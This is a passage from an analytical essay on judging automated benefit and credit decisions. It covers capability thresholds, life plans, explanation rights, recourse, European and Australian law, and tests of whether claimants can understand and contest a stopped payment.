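To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two basic capabilities: material security, with a minimum score of 4, and control over one's environment, with a minimum of 3. The woman whose employer reported her wages twice has two goals, spending time with her children and becoming a nurse. The table gives invented scores for the lives open to her. It leaves out any life she could have reached before the stop only by turning down money.

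| Life | Material security (minimum 4) | Control (minimum 3) | Time with her children | Becoming a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stop: keeps her present hours at work | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Before the stop: cuts her hours to train as a nurse | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| After it: keeps her hours and falls behind with the rent | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| After it: takes extra shifts to pay the rent | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
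| After it, if there is a working appeal: takes extra shifts and appeals | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Before the stop, her two possible lives, (6,5) and (5,4), meet the minimums for security and control, so Q* contains both. If she has no way to appeal, the stop leaves her with (3,1) and (4,2). In the second life, extra shifts keep her just secure enough, but she can do nothing about the decision that made them necessary, and her control of 2 is below the minimum. Neither life qualifies, so Q* is empty and the office has violated the threshold condition.

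A working appeal adds (4,4) to Q. She works the same shifts for the same money, but now she can also do something about the mistake. Since (4,4) meets both minimums, Q* is not empty and the threshold condition holds. But if the appeal form exists only in a language she cannot read, then given her c, the appeal adds nothing to Q.

The office still fails the life-plan condition in her case. Before it stopped paying her, keeping her hours was better for her children and training was better for her career, so neither life beat the other and both belonged to M. Afterwards, no life open to her gives her as much time with her children as keeping her hours did, and none brings her close to becoming a nurse. An assessor who checked only the minimums would pass the office even though its mistake had ruined both plans. The office could fix this by continuing to pay her during the appeal, so that she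 could carry on with either plan.

A situation can also satisfy the life-plan condition but violate the threshold condition, so the model needs both. A person who was fasting could still carry out her plan if all the food in her town disappeared, but Q* would be empty. London and Heidari accept that people may reasonably choose a life below some minimum, such as working very long hours in a job they love, as long as they could have done otherwise.

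### Which "before"?

The example took the day before the stop as its baseline. That is reasonable for this woman because she was entitled to her payment, but it gives strange results in other cases. Suppose a hospital with one nursing vacancy uses software to rank two applicants. The software ranks them correctly, and the hospital hires the better qualified. The other applicant had built her plans around the job and has no equally good alternative. If Q included the life in which she got the job, the refusal violates the life-plan condition. But the hospital did nothing wrong, and hiring her would have violated the same condition for her rival. Nobody with only one job to offer could meet this condition, so it can hardly be a requirement of permissible conduct.

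One solution, which seems to give the right answers, is to look again at what belongs in Q, which contains only lives that a person can reach through her own choices, given the social conditions s. If those conditions include the hospital's rule of hiring the best-qualified applicant, the job was never in a weaker applicant's Q and the refusal took nothing from her. If an applicant was the best qualified and the software misread her certificate, the job was in her Q and the refusal removed it.

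However, this solution depends on which rules go into s. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines a graduate called Jill who prefers civil engineering but becomes a teacher after her society removes engineering from her options because it considers the career unsuitable for women. If any rule that people follow can go into s, engineering was never in Jill's Q, and an employer who rejects her for being a woman would count as taking nothing from her. The baseline should therefore include only rules that an employer may fairly apply.

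London and Heidari use a baseline of this kind when they define coercion. They count a threat to restrict someone's options as coercive only if the person making it has no independent right to impose the restriction. Their life-plan condition lacks such a qualification but seems to need one. The test would then be whether an interaction leaves a person something as good as the plans she was entitled to pursue. A moral principle from outside the model has to determine what she was entitled to. One example is Rubel, Castro and Pham's requirement that everyone subject to a rule could reasonably endorse it.

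The choice of baseline matters a great deal for the 4,000 people whose payments the benefits office rightly stops each year. Many of them have lost their best plans compared with the day before, but not compared with what they were entitled to, because the payments were no longer due. The office has to define entitlement by a claimant's real income, not her recorded income. Otherwise, the woman whose wages were duplicated in the records would also count as not entitled to her payments.

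The threshold condition applies to the 4,000 without that qualification. London and Heidari base it on everyone's shared interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan of life, and people keep that interest when their income rises slightly above a limit. If correctly stopping someone's benefit leaves them no way to live above the minimums, the benefit rules are probably to blame, not the software, but an assessor should still report the outcome.

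Assessing the whole office raises a different question, which is how far to compare it with the old one. Suppose the caseworkers wrongly stopped 1,500 payments a year and the model wrongly stops 1,000. The model is better in that respect. But Bondi, Xu and colleagues argue in *Envisioning Communities* (2021) that a net improvement over the status quo is a poor standard for projects that aim to do good with AI. A total does not show who gains and who loses, and it takes no account of people's rights. The caseworkers' mistakes might have fallen on all kinds of claimants, and the model's mostly on casual workers. Also, if the old office was bad enough, almost any replacement would look like progress.

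Bondi and colleagues would instead judge a project by how far it expands people's capabilities, especially those of the most vulnerable. The assessor still needs a description of the old office to tell what the model changed. But to decide whether the new office is good enough, the assessor should compare it with what claimants are owed and with realistic alternatives, such as keeping the model but continuing payments during an appeal.

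The baseline works least well for people who were already below the minimums. If a claimant was homeless and had no life in Q* before her payment stopped, stopping it cannot empty Q*, so it cannot violate the threshold condition. London and Heidari say in a footnote that others have at least a duty not to reduce her access to basic capabilities any further. Assessors who only counted violations would find none among the worst-off claimants, so assessors should list those people separately.

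### Limits of the model

London and Heidari explicitly say that they do not intend offices to use the model to calculate their compliance automatically, which they expect would raise serious ethical and technical problems. They wrote it to give ethicists and AI developers a common vocabulary. Nobody has an instrument that can tell a 2 from a 3 for control over one's environment, and an office that scored its own appeals would have a motive to choose the higher score. The scores in the example are still useful for showing that the threshold condition depends entirely on the appeal and not on the money.

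The model also describes only what a person can do at the time of the interaction, and London and Heidari note that deciding how long a period to consider is itself an ethical choice. On the day her payment stops, the woman can no longer train as a nurse. If she wins her appeal in two months and the college lets her start late, she may have lost very little over three years, but she may have lost a great deal if the college gives her place to someone else. Assessors should state the period they are using, and it should be short when the harm is urgent, as with rent. Slower changes, such as a gradual loss of skill, need a separate test.

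Treating a life as either in Q or not is another simplification. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) discusses Côté's argument that options can be more or less accessible, while existing measures of freedom treat them as either perfectly accessible or not accessible at all. Côté is writing about weakness of will, which is relevant to appeals. Most claimants could complete a thirty-page form on a good day, but someone who has just lost her income may put it off until after the deadline. It seems sensible to do the calculation twice, once with the appeal in Q and once without it. If the verdict changes, as it does for the woman with the duplicated wages, the assessor needs to find out how hard it is to appeal.

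Finally, London and Heidari assume that a person's values, v, stay the same. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If we judged the ban by his new preferences, it would seem to have done him no harm. The claimant might likewise persuade herself that she never really wanted to be a nurse. The assessor can avoid this mistake by using the values the claimant held before the stop. This will not help people who, as Sen warned, learned long ago to expect little. The threshold condition protects them better, because its minimums do not depend on what anyone wants.

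### Why counting options is not enough

It would be simpler to count a person's options before and after, and there is a well-known argument for doing so. Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, began with three assumptions about how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer:

- All sets with only one option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
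- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Each assumption seems harmless, but together they imply that sets of options can only be ranked by how many options they contain. All sets with a single option offer equal freedom, and adding the same option to each keeps them equal. Repeating this step shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. Since having a second option always gives more freedom than having only the first, the same reasoning shows that a larger set always offers more freedom than a smaller one.

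In the worked example, the woman had two lives open to her before the stop and, without an appeal, two afterwards, so by this count she lost no freedom. With a working appeal she had three, so by the same count the stop made her freer. A defender of counting could reply that she could always have turned the payment down, so she had four lives before the stop and two after it. But then she would have lost just as much freedom if the office had taken away the two worst lives and left her the two best.

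Foster traces the problem to the assumption that all single options are equal. When Foster weakens the other two assumptions but keeps this one, every remaining ranking still depends only on the number of options, though some stop counting at a fixed number and one treats all sets as equal. Sen objects that freedom also depends on the value of the options, so being able to choose only a job you love and being able to choose only one you hate are not equally good. Foster adds that ignoring quality would be understandable if we knew only the number of options. An assessor usually knows more than that and can ask claimants what they want.

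Counting options matches the way many people use the word "freedom". *Freedom counts* (Ferreira et al.) reports an experiment in several countries in which participants compared sets of options available to other people. A large majority ranked the sets by size when asked about freedom, but used a variety of rules when asked about welfare. This is a reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't make counting a good way to judge a benefits office, because the office could raise the count by adding trivial options, such as accepting appeals in three colours of ink.

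Combining quantity with quality is difficult. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion that a ranking by freedom of choice should also take account of a person's preferences. The resulting ranking can be inconsistent. One set can rank at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, without the first ranking at least as high as the third. The only way to rule this out is to assume that the person's preferences already agree with the ranking by freedom. London and Heidari avoid the problem because their conditions do not require a complete ranking. The assessor only has to establish whether any life above the minimums remains, and whether anything left is as good as each of the plans in M.

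### Penalizing an act and making it impossible

Counting can still show one difference that matters for automated systems. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, compares two ways of slowing traffic. A legislature can set a speed limit, publish it, and fine drivers who break it, or manufacturers can build cars that cannot exceed it. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls the second approach technological management. Under a speed limit, drivers have to know the rule and decide whether to obey it. A car that cannot exceed the limit removes that decision, even for a driver rushing an injured child to hospital, who could otherwise break the limit and explain herself later.

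To show that this reduces agency, Lucy adapts a method that the philosophers Ian Carter and Hillel Steiner developed for measuring freedom. In Steiner's formula, a person's freedom is the number of actions she is free to perform, divided by the number she is free or unfree to perform. Suppose the actions are walking down a street, taking a neighbour's orange juice and drinking it, and walking away. Someone who can do all three gets a score of 3/3. If a geofence, a digitally enforced boundary, keeps another person off the neighbour's premises, her score is 2/3. Lucy admits that this calculation would be very complicated for a real society, and claims only that it is possible in principle.

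The obvious objection is that she has lost only the chance to steal a drink. Lucy recognizes that technological management mostly removes opportunities to break the law, and that losing them is regrettable only if agency has value apart from its consequences. Another objection is that people freed from tedious decisions could exercise their agency in more fulfilling ways. Lucy accepts that this might happen but doubts it, because the companies that develop the technology have so far shown little respect for their users' agency.

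The objection about bad acts is weaker when the barrier relies on a record that may be wrong. Suppose the benefits office penalizes claimants who give false information about their wages. The woman can still enter her true wages on the form, and if anyone accuses her of lying, she can show her payslip. If the form instead copies the figure from the wage database and does not let her change it, dishonest claimants can't understate their wages, but she can't correct the mistake either. Lucy makes the same point about a fully digital land register: people's ability to contest an entry is useless unless the designers build in some way to question it.

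In London and Heidari's terms, the penalty may make her nervous about attempting the honest correction but leaves it in Q, whereas the locked form removes it. Counting her options would show that the locked form took away one action, but not that she needed that action to get her payment back.

Making an act impossible can also help claimants. If the wage database had rejected a second report for the same person and month, the woman would not have had her problem, and her employer would have lost only the ability to make that mistake. The database would still need an override, because employers sometimes pay a person twice in a month, for example when they owe back pay. Without an override, that person's record would be wrong, and neither the person nor the employer could correct it.

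## Testing whether people can understand a decision

The woman whose employer reported her wages twice could clear up the problem with one payslip, but only if she knows that the problem is in her wage record. An assessor can test a claimant's understanding by finding out whether she knows four things:

- that software made the decision or largely determined it
- which facts about her the software used
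- why those facts led to this result
- what she can do about it

People often know some of these but not others. *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes two American cases. In one, the Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor of Arkansas for a job, and she found out that her background report included a drug charge against a different Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. So she at least knew which fact was wrong. The screening company had enough data to tell the two women apart, including the applicant's address and Social Security number, but its instant search did not use it.

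Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. Her building's manager screened him with a program called CrimSAFE, which reports whether it has found a disqualifying criminal record but gives no details. The manager refused him, although he had no criminal convictions. Arroyo could not have learned the reason from the manager, who did not know what was in the record either.

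A pilot program in Indiana automated decisions about who qualified for welfare, and some people received denial notices with the reason "failure to cooperate". *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) quotes a state senator who complained that claimants used to be able to phone a caseworker and find out which paper or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call. These claimants had a reason of sorts, but could not tell from it what to do.

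### Why people are owed an explanation

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Justifying one requires showing that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject it because of the burden it imposes. Here the interest is "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them and getting mistakes corrected. It is especially important in institutions, such as a benefits office, that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. The argument also applies to decisions made without computers. Vredenburgh begins with Josef K. in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom officials arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge.

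One objection is that people need only evidence of a mistake, which is often easier to provide than an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer in the family, and that they need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant before they can tell whether using it was unfair.

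Cost is a harder problem. A simple explanation may be too crude to use, a precise one may require an expert, and writing a different one for each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people apply them. The Australian government, for example, checked for benefit overpayments with an algorithm that spread people's yearly income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. Once campaigners publicized this method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing exactly how the software had handled their own case.

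That worked because the flaw was in the rule. In the case of the duplicated wages, the office follows a sensible rule, which is to add up the wages that employers report. The woman could read this rule many times without learning that her record includes one month's pay twice. A free adviser could find the duplicate, but only with access to the record. The right therefore needs to include the facts the office used in the individual case, as well as the rules.

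Rubel and colleagues base a similar argument on autonomy. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively according to one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to make up one's own mind about one's situation. Practical agency gives a person a claim to information about a system if the system has restricted what she can do, the effects on her life are serious, and the information would help her correct or reduce them. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and is presented as judging her on things she is responsible for. Other considerations can outweigh the claim, such as how hard the information is to provide.

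Cognitive agency can support a person's claim to know about a decision even when she can do nothing about it. The philosopher Thomas Hill argued that a kind lie can wrong someone because it prevents her from understanding her own situation, and Rubel and colleagues extend this to withholding information. Arroyo learned the reason for the refusal too late to do anything useful, but she still had a claim to know that an automated check led to it and that the check had not considered her son's present condition. Similarly, many of the 4,000 claimants whose payments the benefits office rightly stops cannot get the payments back, but they can reasonably want to know why they lost them.

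An office might object that hardly anyone would use this information. Rubel and colleagues point out that doctors should tell patients about a treatment even though few then refuse it.

Other philosophers doubt that such a right exists in most cases. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg reject several of the most popular versions, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. According to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a short summary from MINT Research, a group they are affiliated with, they accept that explanations can serve important purposes but think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

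This seems more convincing for some decisions than for others. An employer who uses software to find promising recruits may have no fixed rule to explain, because the software's job is to discover what predicts success. Any simple account of how the software chooses is likely to be partly wrong. The benefits office has a fixed rule, the income limit, and uses the score only to pick out people who probably exceed it. The office can therefore show each claimant the income figure that put her over the limit without explaining the score. If it has no such figure, it has stopped her payment on suspicion, and explaining the score would not justify that.

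### Rules, weights and nearest cases

An explanation can give the general rule, the weight of each factor in one decision, or the nearest case that would have had a different result. Suppose a lender multiplies an applicant's income, in tens of thousands of euros, by 2, subtracts 3 for each missed payment, and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant who earns 30,000 euros and has missed one payment scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3, so the lender turns her down.

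If she knows the general rule, she can work out her score before she applies and check the lender's arithmetic afterwards. She can also object to the rule itself, perhaps because one missed payment lowers her score as much as 15,000 euros of income would raise it. Few learned models are this simple. Vredenburgh describes a common technique in which computer scientists build a simpler model with explicit rules, then test whether it gives the same results as the original on new cases. But if the two models sometimes disagree, people may think they understand a decision when the reason they were given is false.

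The weights in her case are 6 points for income and −3 for the missed payment. They would help her decide what to check first, probably the missed payment, since nothing else lowered her score. But weights depend on whom she is compared with, and these compare her with someone who has no income and no missed payments. Suppose the lender instead compares her with a typical applicant who earns 35,000 euros, has never missed a payment and scores 7. Then she loses 1 point for income and 3 for the missed payment. Her income counts in her favour in the first comparison and against her in the second, and both are correct, so the lender has to state which comparison it is making.

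A counterfactual explanation describes the most similar case that would have had a different result. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned 40,000 euros. Rubel and colleagues like these explanations because they are easy to understand and often contain what people need to respond. They are most useful to someone who plans to apply again.

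None of the three would be quite enough for the woman with the duplicated wages. Suppose the income limit is 1,800 euros a month, she earned 1,200, and the duplicate raised her recorded wages to 2,400. The office could truthfully tell her that it stops payments above 1,800 euros, that wages were the main factor, and that it would have kept paying her if her recorded wages had been 1,800 or less. She could work out that the office had the wrong figure, but not where it came from. She would see the duplicate immediately if the office showed her the two entries of 1,200 euros from the same employer for the same month.

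### Finding a change that works

Recourse is a change that a decision subject can make to get a different result under the same rule. Mathematically, the problem is to find the cheapest feasible change that alters the result. For the loan applicant, let e be extra income in tens of thousands of euros, and let m be the number of missed payments that she gets removed from her record. Her new score would be:

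2(3 + e) − 3(1 − m) = 3 + 2e + 3m

Her recourse problem is then:

minimize c(e, m), subject to 3 + 2e + 3m ≥ 5 and (e, m) in F

Here c is the effort and money a change would take, and F is the set of changes she could really make. She has only one missed payment, so m is either 0 or 1. If the missed payment stays on her record, she needs to earn 10,000 euros more (e = 1) to bring her score to exactly 5. If she clears it, she scores 6 without any extra income.

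The loan data do not show which change would be easier for her. Many methods use the numerical size of a change as a substitute for its difficulty and favor small changes, but the answer can then depend on the units. If income is measured in tens of thousands of euros, the extra income is a change of 1, the same as removing one missed payment. In thousands, it is a change of 10, so clearing the record looks much easier. In hundreds of thousands, it is only 0.1, so earning more looks easier. Researchers can rescale each factor by how much it varies among applicants. This solves the problem of units but still treats a given change as equally hard for everyone.

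We must also ask who could make either change. A self-employed electrician who turns work away might be able to earn another 10,000 euros within a year. A pensioner probably could not, and neither could a care worker on a fixed wage who looks after two children in the evenings. An applicant whose bank recorded a missed payment by mistake may be able to clear it with a statement. If she really missed the payment, she may have to wait years for the lender to stop counting it. For a pensioner who really missed one, no change in F would get her approved. She has no recourse, even though the lender could truthfully tell her that it would have approved her if she had earned 10,000 euros more.

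Recourse is the wrong remedy when the record is false. A program that looked for the smallest change to the duplicated wages would treat 2,400 euros as the woman's real income and advise her to earn 600 euros a month less.

### Recourse as a recommendation

In *From Explanation to Recommendation*, Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) argue that recourse is a recommendation, not an explanation. An explanation should help people understand a decision, while a recommendation should help them get a result they want. For example, a lender could truthfully tell an applicant, "If you were younger, we would have approved the loan." This explains the refusal but offers no recourse, because the applicant can't become younger.

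Good advice can also leave out the main reason for a decision. Suppose the lender also subtracts 2 points from applicants over 60. An older applicant with the same income and missed payment scores 1, and clearing her record would only bring her to 4. The lender could advise her to earn 20,000 euros more, which would get her the loan. But she would not learn that a younger applicant would need only half that increase, or could get the loan just by clearing the record. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien warn that recourse can hide bias in this way. Applicants therefore need the explanation as well as the advice.

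Sullivan and Verreault-Julien use the capability approach to judge recommendations. A recommendation gives someone recourse only if she has a real opportunity to carry it out, which depends on her conversion factors. Someone with depression, for example, may need more resources than other people to reach the same level of motivation. Social norms also matter, since a woman might dismiss advice to get more education because her community would frown on it, even if she is physically able to follow it. In the loan example, both F and c therefore differ from person to person. Of the recommendations someone could follow, the better ones also expand what else she can do, as improving her health or education might.

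Since a lender rarely knows an applicant's circumstances, Sullivan and Verreault-Julien recommend offering several options that vary in speed and in the resources they need. Only 16 of the 60 recourse algorithms in a survey they cite did anything to make the options diverse. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also want user studies to find out how many options help, because a long list can overwhelm people. But they are wary of leaving out an option because it looks too hard, since the applicant may know better than the designers what she can manage.

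They are relaxed about people using recommendations to game a system, because from the user's point of view this is another way to achieve something she values. They accept that there may be other reasons to prevent it. A benefits office clearly has one, since the money is for people who qualify. Vredenburgh suggests that institutions could explain what causes the outcome they care about, such as loan repayment, instead of explaining the proxies they measure. Borrowers who followed such advice would become more likely to repay. Such advice is less useful for benefits, because the office does not want people to change their lives to qualify. It should mostly tell them how to correct a record or report a change in income.

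### What people learn from explanations

Explanations that seem clear to their designers do not always help the people who read them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports an influential series of experiments with 3,800 participants, using models that predicted the prices of New York apartments. Some participants saw a model that used two features of each apartment, and others saw one that used eight. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, and others could not.

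Participants who could see inside the model with two features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggested that seeing inside the model gave people too much information to take in. An explanation can therefore help people predict what a model will do while making them worse at recognizing when it is wrong.

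The participants in these experiments estimated the prices of apartments they had never seen. A claimant knows more about her own wages than the model has on record, so she may be better than they were at spotting an error if the letter includes the relevant figure, though worry about the rent may make her worse at it. The experiments are a good reason not to assume that more detail helps, but they can't establish how a benefits letter should look.

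In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) studied what people would want to do with explanations. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a patient's drug dosage, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in computer science courses. The researchers identified 12 kinds of information that participants relied on and 60 actions they took or wanted to take. Some actions took place within the system, such as opening a patient's record, and others outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. The rest were changes in a person's own beliefs or choices. For instance, one doctor expected to trust the system more after seeing which variables it used.

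Designers could use this list to state what they expect people to do with each piece of information, and then test whether people do it. The interviews did not test whether the information led to better decisions, and the participants were professionals, not the patients or students the decisions were about. The doctor's answer also illustrates the risk of increasing people's trust in a system that does not deserve it. An office should therefore not treat claimants' trust in a letter as evidence that they understand it.

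### What the law requires

The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused a contract for 10 euros a month to an Austrian customer, called CK in the court papers. It refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and another Austrian court asked for guidance on what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

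The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that people can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show them which of their data the company used. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from providing one. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The national court could, however, accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

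The ruling also requires a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Member states cannot decide in advance that trade secrets take priority, as an Austrian law generally did.

A technical expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year. She could then have checked whether the explanation was true. A short summary is easier to read, but she had to trust it, and the one she received did not match the decision. The court partly addressed this by requiring the company to explain any mismatch between the two. It also noted that people have a separate right to see their data and check its accuracy. For the woman with the duplicated wages, that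 right could be more useful than an explanation of the scoring.

Australia is about to introduce a disclosure duty that covers more systems but provides less information about each decision. The OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), from the country's privacy regulator, traces the duty to a 2024 law and gives its starting date as 10 December 2026. HopgoodGanim Lawyers, in *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, explain that it applies to organisations covered by the Privacy Act when three conditions are met:

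- An organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it.
- One could reasonably expect the decision to affect someone's rights or interests significantly.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

The Australian transparency duty can cover a spreadsheet with automated formulas or a program that makes recommendations for a manager to approve. The European right to an explanation, by contrast, applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Gilbert + Tobin, in *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, add that the Australian duty applies to decisions made after it takes effect, even if the organisation collected the data before then.

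Organisations will have to list in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information their programs use, the kinds of decisions programs make alone, and the kinds they help people make. They generally do not have to publish source code, and the law does not create a general right to human review. If the benefits office were subject to this duty, a claimant who found and read its policy would learn that it used software and wage records, but not what was in her own record, why her payment stopped or what to do next. The European explanation covers more of this, but she has to ask for it, and an office could comply with either law while sending her a letter she cannot use.

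### A test for the office's letters

An assessor can find out whether the letters work by giving people a case with a known mistake and asking them what is wrong. Suppose the office recruits 400 people who resemble its claimants in age, education and first language. Each receives a fictional claimant's payslips and a letter stopping the payment. Half of them, chosen at random, get the present letter, which gives only "change of circumstances" as the reason. The others get a revised one:

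> We use software to check claims. It found that your recorded wages for March were 2,400 euros. The limit is 1,800 euros. Your employer sent us two reports for March, each for 1,200 euros, and we added them together. If this is wrong, send us your March payslip or call this number.

Within each group, half the participants get a case in which the employer reported the same wages twice. The others get one in which both reports are correct, because the claimant also received 1,200 euros in back pay that month. The assessor then asks everyone what the office got wrong, if anything, and what they would do next. The questions should be open-ended, because a list of possible answers would reveal the mistake.

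The test needs correct cases because otherwise a letter that made everyone suspicious would look like a success. Suppose that, among people given a mistaken case, 10 of 100 find the mistake with the present letter and 70 of 100 find it with the revised letter. Among people given a correct case and the revised letter, suppose 10 of 100 wrongly report a mistake. If real claimants responded the same way, about 700 of the 1,000 people whose payments the office wrongly stops each year would know what was wrong, compared with 100 now. But about 400 of the 4,000 people whose payments it rightly stops would wrongly think there was a mistake, and the office would have to answer their complaints.

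The average could hide large differences, so the assessor should also report the results by first language and reading ability. If native speakers usually find the mistake and other people rarely do, the office needs translations or advisers, and it can then repeat the test to see whether they help. Asking people whether the letter was clear is not a substitute for the test, since someone can find it clear and still miss the duplicate.

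A test with fictional cases cannot reproduce the stress of losing an income. The office should also contact people whose payments it stopped by mistake and later restored, and ask when they first knew what had gone wrong. If most of them found out only when a clerk told them, the letter did not work, even if it did well in the test.

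## Testing whether people can contest a decision

A claimant who spots the duplicated wages in her letter knows what went wrong, but she still has no payment. To get it back, she has to persuade someone who can change the decision, which may be difficult even when she is clearly right.

When a person contests a decision, the office has to justify it to her. Recourse instead requires her to change her own situation to fit the rule. A rejected borrower who takes on extra work to reach the lender's threshold has used recourse. If she instead proves that she made a payment the lender recorded as missed, she has contested the refusal and can get the loan without changing her situation.

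A person may contest a decision because the record is wrong, because the office misapplied its own rule, or because the rule is unlawful or unfair. Many appeals procedures allow only some of these arguments, so an assessor should find out which ones the appeals staff can consider. An appeal that relies on the same record as the original decision will usually repeat its mistakes. For example, if staff only check whether a stop matches the wage database, the woman whose employer reported her wages twice would lose, because the database does contain 2,400 euros for March.

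Recourse is more useful than an appeal to someone whom the lender or office has judged correctly, since she has nothing to gain from appealing. But it is a poor substitute for an appeal, because a company that gives every rejected applicant friendly advice on raising her score can seem responsive without having to admit an error.

### What a working challenge needs

Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that American law should let people challenge decisions made by AI, and they look to existing dispute procedures for models. These procedures vary in how much the law spells out. A law can declare that people may contest a decision and leave the details to the decision-maker, or it can set deadlines and duties.

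American credit card law sets out in detail how to contest a charge. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles. Until then, it may not try to collect the disputed amount or report it as overdue. If the law had given cardholders only a "right to contest", card companies would have set these terms themselves, probably less generously.

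A claimant can effectively challenge a benefits office's decision only if she has notice, reasons, enough time, help if she needs it, access to someone who can change the result, and nothing to fear from trying. She needs all of these, since even an excellent tribunal can't help her if she doesn't know it exists.

People must be told that they can object, as well as what was decided. Almost 40 percent of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a human to step in when software decides about them, according to a survey by the Dutch data protection authority cited in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). People also need the reasons for the decision, because without them a claimant may send her tenancy agreement when the office needed her March payslip.

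Deadlines should bind both sides. The claimant needs enough time to get a payslip from an employer who may be slow to admit an error, and the office has to answer before she suffers the harm the appeal was meant to prevent. If her savings will last three weeks, a decision in her favour after ten may come too late to save her tenancy.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered both the help people need to contest a decision and the hardship they may face while doing so. New York City let welfare recipients object in writing before it ended their payments, but offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while she waited. It also held that written objections were not enough, since many recipients could not write well enough to argue their case and could not get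 professional help. Recipients had to be able to appear in person before an impartial decision-maker, question witnesses and bring a lawyer if they had one.

The Court was less demanding in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), where it let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing. It set out three things to weigh: how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and the decisions rested largely on medical reports, which the Court considered fairly reliable.

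By the same reasoning, the benefits office should usually hear from claimants before it stops their payments. Claimants have low incomes, one in five decisions to stop payments is a mistake, and a payslip is easy to check.

The office could fairly object that some people who no longer qualify would appeal just to keep the money coming. It could recover the money from those who lose, but then an honest claimant who is unsure of her case might not appeal for fear of debt. A reasonable compromise might be to keep paying for a short fixed period, decide the appeal within it, and recover money only from people who lied. The office should also make sure that an appeal does not raise a claimant's score or otherwise count against her later.

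Access to someone with power is easy to fake. The office's caseworkers answer the telephone, but they cannot restore a payment, so calling them doesn't count as contesting the decision. PPC Land reports that Kenya's data regulator adopted a better arrangement in 2026, requiring that people be able to contest automated decisions with a human who has the authority to reverse them. It takes a separate test to check whether that person reconsiders the case or only signs it.

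Designers can make decisions easier or harder to contest. *Contestable AI by Design*, by Alfrink, Keller, Kortuem and colleagues (2023), reviews earlier research and concludes that developers should plan for disputes from the start. It recommends features such as explanations, channels for requesting human review, and tools that let outsiders examine a system. It does not test whether these features get more mistakes corrected, but some of their advantages are easy to see. For example, if the benefits office keeps a copy of the record the software used, a claimant can still prove what it said, even if her employer has since quietly corrected the entry.

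### What the number of appeals can hide

Suppose the benefits office has improved its letter. Of the 1,000 people whose payments it wrongly stops in a year, 600 now understand the letter. The number might be somewhat higher in a test with fictional cases, because real claimants are also worried about paying rent. Half of those 600 appeal, and 80 percent of the appeals succeed.

| Stage | People with a wrongly stopped payment | Lost at this stage |
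|---|---|---|
| Payment wrongly stopped | 1,000 | – |
| Understand the notice | 600 | 400 |
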